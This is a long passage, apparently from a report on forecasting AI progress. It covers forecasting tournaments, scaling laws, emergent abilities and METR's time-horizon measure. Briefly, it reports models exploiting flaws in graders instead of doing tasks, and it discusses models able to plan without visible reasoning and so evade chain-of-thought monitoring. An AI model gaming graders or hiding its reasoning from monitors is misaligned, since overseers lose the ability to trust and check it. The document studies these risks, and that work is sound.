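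Superforecasters can also give inconsistent answers. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance that world output would, in some year, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so neither group's answers are consistent. The institute did not pay for accuracy in this follow-up survey, and the two questions were worded differently, but a threefold contradiction among the experts suggests that many of them had no settled view.

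### Why the forecasts were too low

When the 2021 forecasters made their predictions, the only published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither had used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before answering. Having so little data explains why their central forecast was wrong, but it should also have led them to spread their probabilities widely instead of giving such a narrow range.

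Part of the narrowness came from Hypermind's software, which capped how wide a distribution could be, but the cap was not the main problem. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained about it in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the cap. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without a cap. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

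A shortage of data also does not explain Hypermind's second miss on MMLU, because by then the forecasters had seen a year of rapid progress. That explanation does fit later results, since Epoch AI found that the 2025 survey's median forecasts, made with several years of scores available, were mostly close.

A participant in both contests suspected anchoring, in which people start from a number they see and adjust too little. Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question. The 72.5% forecast for MMLU, which was below what existing methods could reach, looks like an example. But Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters knew the same scores and did well, so seeing the current score cannot cause the error by itself.

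Inattention is a better-supported explanation. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score that Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt's explanation is that they had missed the Minerva result. They raised their forecasts in later stages, and at least one written rationale cited his first review as a warning not to underestimate progress again. They still gave the eventual MATH result less than a one in ten chance.

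Some of the most useful information was secret. The same participant who suspected anchoring knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and did not answer the MMLU question in either contest. Forecasters without such access were predicting a score that already existed.

Growing investment is harder to test, because Steinhardt's reviews do not cover the contest's questions about computing use. If Epoch AI's much higher estimates of spending growth were right, the tournament's superforecasters expected too little of it. This matters a good deal for MMLU, since Steinhardt credits most of the 2023 gain to larger models, but less for MATH. He had estimated that a larger, better-trained model would add about 6 points on MATH in the second year, and the actual gain was 18. He thinks much of the rest came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which a forecaster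 could have missed even after predicting spending perfectly.

Some tournament teams also argued for later dates by pointing to failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and to what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for earlier hype may have made the tournament's forecasts less accurate.

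### What a plain trend line would have predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is limited evidence against human judgement, because the comparison covers all the subjects together and many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, where simple rules do well.

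A trend line would not have improved the 2022 forecast for MATH. Assuming no change from 6.9% would have given an error of 43 points, compared with the forecasters' 38. The only measurable trend was across models of different sizes, and it was nearly flat. MATH's creators had concluded from it that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. A forecaster who relied on that trend would have predicted less progress than the contest's forecasters did.

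A year later, extrapolating the recent steep rise would have produced forecasts that were too high instead of too low. Another fourteenfold rise in the odds of a correct answer would have taken the top MATH score to 93% by June 2023, 24 points above the actual score. Steinhardt came much closer by combining overall trends with a list of specific improvements that researchers were likely to make and a guess at what each would add. He forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data as well, and that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Minerva. The list still gave him reasons to expect some progress, but not a repeat of the previous year's jump.

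Past progress on other benchmarks might have helped forecasters most in 2021. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. The odds of a correct answer rose twelvefold, close to the rise on MATH. A forecaster who knew of such cases would have had good reason to think the chance of a 50% score on MATH was more than negligible. But the reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result, and one hand-picked case cannot show how common such jumps are. Estimating that would have required first-year scores from many benchmarks, including those on which models made no progress.

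## Predicting scores from training compute, and abilities that appear suddenly

When benchmark scores are nearly flat, as on MATH in 2021, developers can still extrapolate the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss changes far more predictably than most benchmark scores. A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

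The loss falls smoothly as a developer uses more compute for training, because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens and a slightly better prediction of any of them lowers it slightly. A benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks, and a model usually gets no credit for an answer that is almost right. A model can therefore improve for a long time before its score rises.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

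OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the loss that OpenAI made shortly after it began training the model. The formula was:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the three constants to smaller models trained in the same way, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

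OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Small models solve some of these problems so rarely that nobody can measure their success rate. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how hard smaller models found them. Within a group, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate:

−average of log(success rate) = *αC*⁻ᵏ

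The logarithm shows progress that a normal score hides. A model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 has improved tenfold, but would probably score zero both times on a single attempt. The smaller models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

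Forecasting across a factor of 1,000 in compute is impressive, but OpenAI's forecast covers only problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. A new ability would have shown up in the 15 problems that OpenAI set aside. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

The method failed completely on some tasks. OpenAI's example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

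### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose steeply. GPT-3, for example, began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10²² training calculations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

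Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ calculations, scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general type of design and about eight times the compute. More compute was enough, even though the people who knew GPT-3 best had a plausible explanation that pointed to its design.

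Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They found that on six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer had been improving in small models while the score stayed flat. They did not think this solved the problem, because the improving loss neither explained the jump nor let them predict when it would come.

### All-or-nothing scoring

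Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made much more of that hidden improvement. They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the answer, then:

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

The same arithmetic applies to any task whose steps must all succeed. Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the chance of completing ten steps from 35% (0.90¹⁰) to 90% (0.99¹⁰).

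| Accuracy on each step | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The fifty-step task looks impossible until the model is very good at each step. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time and tries 100 different ten-step tasks has a better than even chance of failing them all and scoring zero, even though it has a small chance of solving each one.

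Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also deliberately made gradual improvement in image classifiers look like a sudden jump, by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

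They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those rules. The experiments are better evidence, because they show that strict scoring can create a jump and that it did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. They don't show that strict scoring created all the other jumps, and the researchers say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

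### What this means for someone who fears a sudden ability

If a harmful task has ten steps and fails when any step fails, a model that improves from 90% to 99% success per step goes from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. Jason Wei made a similar point about arithmetic in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the right answer is what matters. So even if the scoring argument is correct, the danger arrives no more gradually.

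Measuring success on single steps could give earlier warning. A tester who had done so would have seen the rate rise from 80% to 90%, and could have calculated the success rate on the whole task if it reached 99%. But the tester must know the steps in advance and be able to score each one. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that independence is false even for tokens. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, its success rate rises to 95% per step, and from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task. A tester who scored only first attempts at each step would miss this improvement.

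Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the argument also can't be used to predict which measures will show a sudden jump, or when. The right measure is much easier to choose once the jump has happened.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss had dropped below a certain level. This is the best evidence that some jumps are not artefacts of scoring, because scoring a multiple-choice answer does not involve multiplying probabilities across a long chain of tokens.

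Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a model assigns 30% to the correct option. If the other three get 25%, 25% and 20%, it answers correctly. If they get 35%, 20% and 15%, it answers wrongly, even though the correct option still has 30%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

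Luck in training may matter too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results on longer sums fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. That measure was still strict, because it counted only the worst token in each answer. If larger models behave the same way, a developer who trains one small model could see no sign of an ability that another run of the same size would have shown.

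### Forecasting from weaker models

One remedy is to use many more models. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) by fitting S-curves to the scores of public models from several developers, with training compute as the input. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that pooling developers has a weakness, because some get much more ability than others from the same compute.

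They replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They took 77 models from 21 families, collected their scores on standard benchmarks, and looked for a few underlying quantities that would reproduce most of the differences. One quantity accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. Within each family, the main quantity rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The score on a new task then followed a logistic curve:

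task score = logistic(*β* · *S* + *α*)

*S* stands for a model's three ability measures, and *β* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each task. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models with the least compute and tested them on the other 30. Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores with much smaller squared errors than curves based on compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute limit for the fitting models to a quarter of its usual value, because too many models under the usual limit already had near-perfect scores.

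Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than a test on old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

The method gives limited early warning because it needs the new model's own scores on other benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues, for example, predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. The method can therefore forecast an untested ability of an existing model, but forecasting a future model requires first predicting its general ability, either from training compute within one model family or by extending a trend. The method also needs some weak models that score at least slightly above chance on the task being forecast.

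In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every existing model scores no better than chance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that it lets weaker models, those with a higher training loss, begin to improve on the task. With more examples, even weaker models begin to improve.

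Snell and colleagues took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of its training and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the loss at which scores began to rise. They then extrapolated the relationship between the amount of data and this loss down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, to forecast the loss at which scores would begin to rise without fine-tuning. They checked the forecast against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

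On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. How accurate that is depends on the size of the model. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2, the researchers put the turning point on a hard programming benchmark 0.15 nats beyond the largest version. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it, compared with 70 billion in the largest version. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would be a factor of two or three in model size. Nobody can check the LLaMA 2 forecast, because Meta did not train a larger model on the same data.

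Snell and colleagues also measured how far ahead the method can forecast, by removing the most advanced models from the data until the forecast failed. If we assume, for illustration, that the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, their results convert to time as follows.

| Benchmark | Warning, in compute | Warning, in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
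| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

On the same assumption, OpenAI's factor of 1,000 for HumanEval would correspond to five years, but OpenAI started from problems that small models could sometimes solve. A year's notice of an ability that no current model shows would still be valuable. To get such notice of a dangerous ability, a developer would need examples of the dangerous task and would have to train models to be better at it. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for agents, which must combine many skills.

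### Behaviours too rare to appear in tests

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because more people use the model, even though the model hasn't changed. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a million requests will almost certainly produce it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated the probability that each request would produce the behaviour, even when the model usually refused. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and statistical theory describes how such extremes grow as a sample gets larger. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests, and fitted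 a straight line. Extending the line estimates how likely the riskiest request in a much larger sample is to produce the behaviour.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, where they could check the forecasts against samples of up to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

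A factor of ten is a generous definition of success, and the average error was larger still, at 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors could be small in absolute terms. In a more realistic test, which sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

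The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble the test requests. People who want to misuse a model will try another approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test for that.

### How often the relationship breaks down

Each of these remedies comes with successful examples, which makes it hard to tell how often a forecaster should expect it to work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

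They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and showed three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave models a different number of answer choices. On one reading-comprehension task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code.

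The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts, and some of the failures may reflect thin data. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar in loss. The trend was clearer in the study whose models had a wider range of losses. Still, a forecaster who picks a new task and assumes that its score will follow the loss takes a considerable risk. OpenAI controlled how it trained every model and could drop the problems it couldn't measure, advantages that most forecasters lack.

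More recent work narrows down when the assumption is safe. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their size and architecture differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. Better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity. The data condition seriously limits forecasting, because developers change their data from one generation of models to the next.

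### The missed forecast on unwritten reasoning

In 2026, a forecast of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning proved badly wrong within months, even though it was based on several years of scores. Developers read this written reasoning, or chain of thought, to check what a model is planning, and they lose that check if the model can plan without it. *Think Fast* measured the ability as a time horizon, based on how long tasks take people. Its median forecast, using data from 2019 to April 2026, was 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

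In September 2026 they ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is above the forecast for 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. Fitting the usual curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, which the researchers did not believe. So they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Adding only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave 43 minutes, and dropping the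 saturated benchmarks gave 9 minutes.

The size of the miss therefore depends partly on invented data. In an appendix, the researchers suggest comparing 3 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.5, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes for Astra on the 16 benchmarks that still gave usable results. That would mean no progress, but it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered. The raw scores don't depend on any of these choices, and they rose by an average of 19.5 percentage points. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Scores rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The researchers used a different prompt for Astra, but they doubt that this affected the comparison much.

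If the level was 3 minutes in April 2026, the forecast of 7 minutes by the start of 2028 implied a doubling about every 16 months. A rise to between 15 and 40 minutes by September means two to four doublings in five months. But the starting point was very uncertain. The 95% range for GPT-5.5 ran from under a minute to 62 minutes, which included the whole of the later estimate for Astra. The median forecast of 7 minutes therefore seemed more precise than it was.

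The gains were especially large on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as following a chain of references, where accuracy rose from 63% to 100%. This may reflect a change in how OpenAI built or trained the model, which forecasters could not have seen from past scores. Readers of the results disagreed about the danger. One thought Astra might already be effectively impossible to monitor, while another argued that an hour of hidden thought is too little for serious long-term planning if AI companies are moderately competent. Based on the forecast, a developer would have expected to have until about 2028 to build a substitute for reading models' reasoning before models passed 7 minutes, but had about five months from the forecast's last data.

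## METR's time horizon: extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The forecast that GPT-6 Astra exceeded was for a time horizon. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025 to track the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The measure has no maximum, so METR could plot GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds at most, on the same chart as models that complete tasks of several hours. Many forecasts, including the scenario AI 2027, now start from that chart's trend.

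### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR needs tasks that a computer can mark. Most of its tasks are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with full instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

Human professionals attempt the tasks first. They have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen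 and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

METR then gives the model a scaffold and runs it six to eight times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited flaws in the marking program instead of doing the work. The process takes a week or two per model.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. It can be written as:

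*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR picks the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's passes and failures, and gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

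A model with a five-hour horizon can be quite unreliable on tasks that take one hour. Suppose that *h* is 5 hours and *β* is 0.6, roughly the slope that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The model then has a 72% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Its 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*), or about 30 minutes.

The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average over tasks, some of which a model solves much more reliably than others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and was inconsistent on the rest. People worried about a particular dangerous task therefore learn fairly little about it from the horizon.

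The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this chart means a constant doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, estimating a model's horizon does not use its release date, so the method does not force the growth to look exponential.

### The seven-month doubling and where it leads

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted this trend much better than straight-line growth in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-curve because it saw no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly shift the estimated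 ceiling.

Extending the trend line gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, with the time horizon doubling every three to five months. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on only six models.

A horizon that starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months reaches *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025. The table extrapolates from that figure using the original doubling time and two shorter ones that fit later data better.

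| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in December 2026 | Horizon of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 18 hours | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 48 hours | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 61 hours | May 2027 |

After thirteen months the fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of more than three, and their dates for when AI can complete month-long tasks are 17 months apart. Even the slowest forecast gives a date earlier than METR's original one of 2030, because progress in 2025 was faster than the original trend. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

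Forecasters have to judge whether to extrapolate the long trend or the recent one. A long record averages out luck with individual models, but it is slow to reflect a real change in pace. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she compromised on a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March thought that much too low.

### How new tasks changed an old trend

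In January 2026, METR expanded its benchmark from 170 tasks to 228, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly marked. METR then retested 14 models. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
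|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old values in both columns. The other rows show a faster trend, although the models had not changed. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 two years later, a 34-fold rise, or a doubling every 4.7 months. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, an 89-fold rise, or a doubling every 3.7 months.

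METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It switched to new testing software in the same revision. On identical tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78, but METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the new software.

The revision raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had human timings. The lengths of the rest were estimated, so for the newest models the scale in hours is based largely on expert judgement, even though their passes and failures are measured.

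METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. If the starting horizon is 5 hours, that range implies a horizon of 27 to 65 hours by December 2026. The starting point is uncertain too. METR's range for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks is 170 to 729 minutes, which would grow to between 23 and 98 hours by December 2026 at a doubling time of 131 days. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

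### Running out of long tasks

Even the larger suite was too easy within weeks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones. That month METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the range as 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

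Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, so if a model fails only a few long tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on those tasks and the curve's assumed shape. The blogger shash42 complained about this in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), when only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly, and a developer could achieve them by training on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

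In a March analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry measured how sensitive the estimates had become. He changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

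Leaving out the tasks whose text is public had a larger effect, cutting the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Contamination would also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. The analysis came after METR found an error in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting the error lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

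On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview had reached or passed that limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits its own trend to METR's data and follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours.

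The rule keeps bad measurements out of the trend, but it also removes the models that would show whether progress was speeding up. METR's chart gained no new models between May and its update in November, so an observer waiting for it to cross a warning threshold, such as 40 hours, would have had no new data for half a year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon more than triples in that time.

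### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new measurements, published on 20 November 2026. The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

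Astra was in use by September, ten months after Opus 4.5. The time horizon grew from 5 hours to 40 in that period, which is three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The seven-month trend would have given about 13 hours by September. For that trend to still hold, the human times in the new suite would have to be about three times too long compared with those in the old one. That isn't impossible, since Faisal reports that most of the new times are estimates, but a sceptic would have to explain why the errors are all in the same direction.

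Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI systems that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

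A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Such checks are easy to set up in coding and mathematics, but hard when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the weak results did not surprise him.

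Nobody can yet fit a trend to these results, because METR has only a few tasks of this kind and a staff member's judgement that a design is above or below the bar can't be converted into hours. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The 3.6-month doubling therefore describes work that a program or a clear standard can check. How far it applies to AI research as a whole is a separate question, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used other evidence to study research at Anthropic.

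### Does ten times longer mean equally harder?

A forecaster who extends METR's line assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds about the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR models difficulty as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced that line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same curve for every AI model. They held out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Their predictions did better than the straight-line version's on all twelve scores they used.

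Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

This affects the estimates for older models more than those for current ones. Models from the GPT-4 period had horizons inside the flat stretch, and some of their revised estimates fall outside METR's 95% ranges. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

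Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability accurately but in somewhat misleading units. If so, it is more reliable for judging whether progress is speeding up than for predicting when an AI will be able to do a week's work.

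The larger problem is with tasks longer than 30 hours, which the old suite did not include. Difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate. If it levelled off between a working week (40 hours) and a working month (167 hours), a small gain in ability could move the horizon from one to the other almost at once. A warning threshold set at 40 hours would then give far less notice than the trend suggests. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon would stall while models kept improving.

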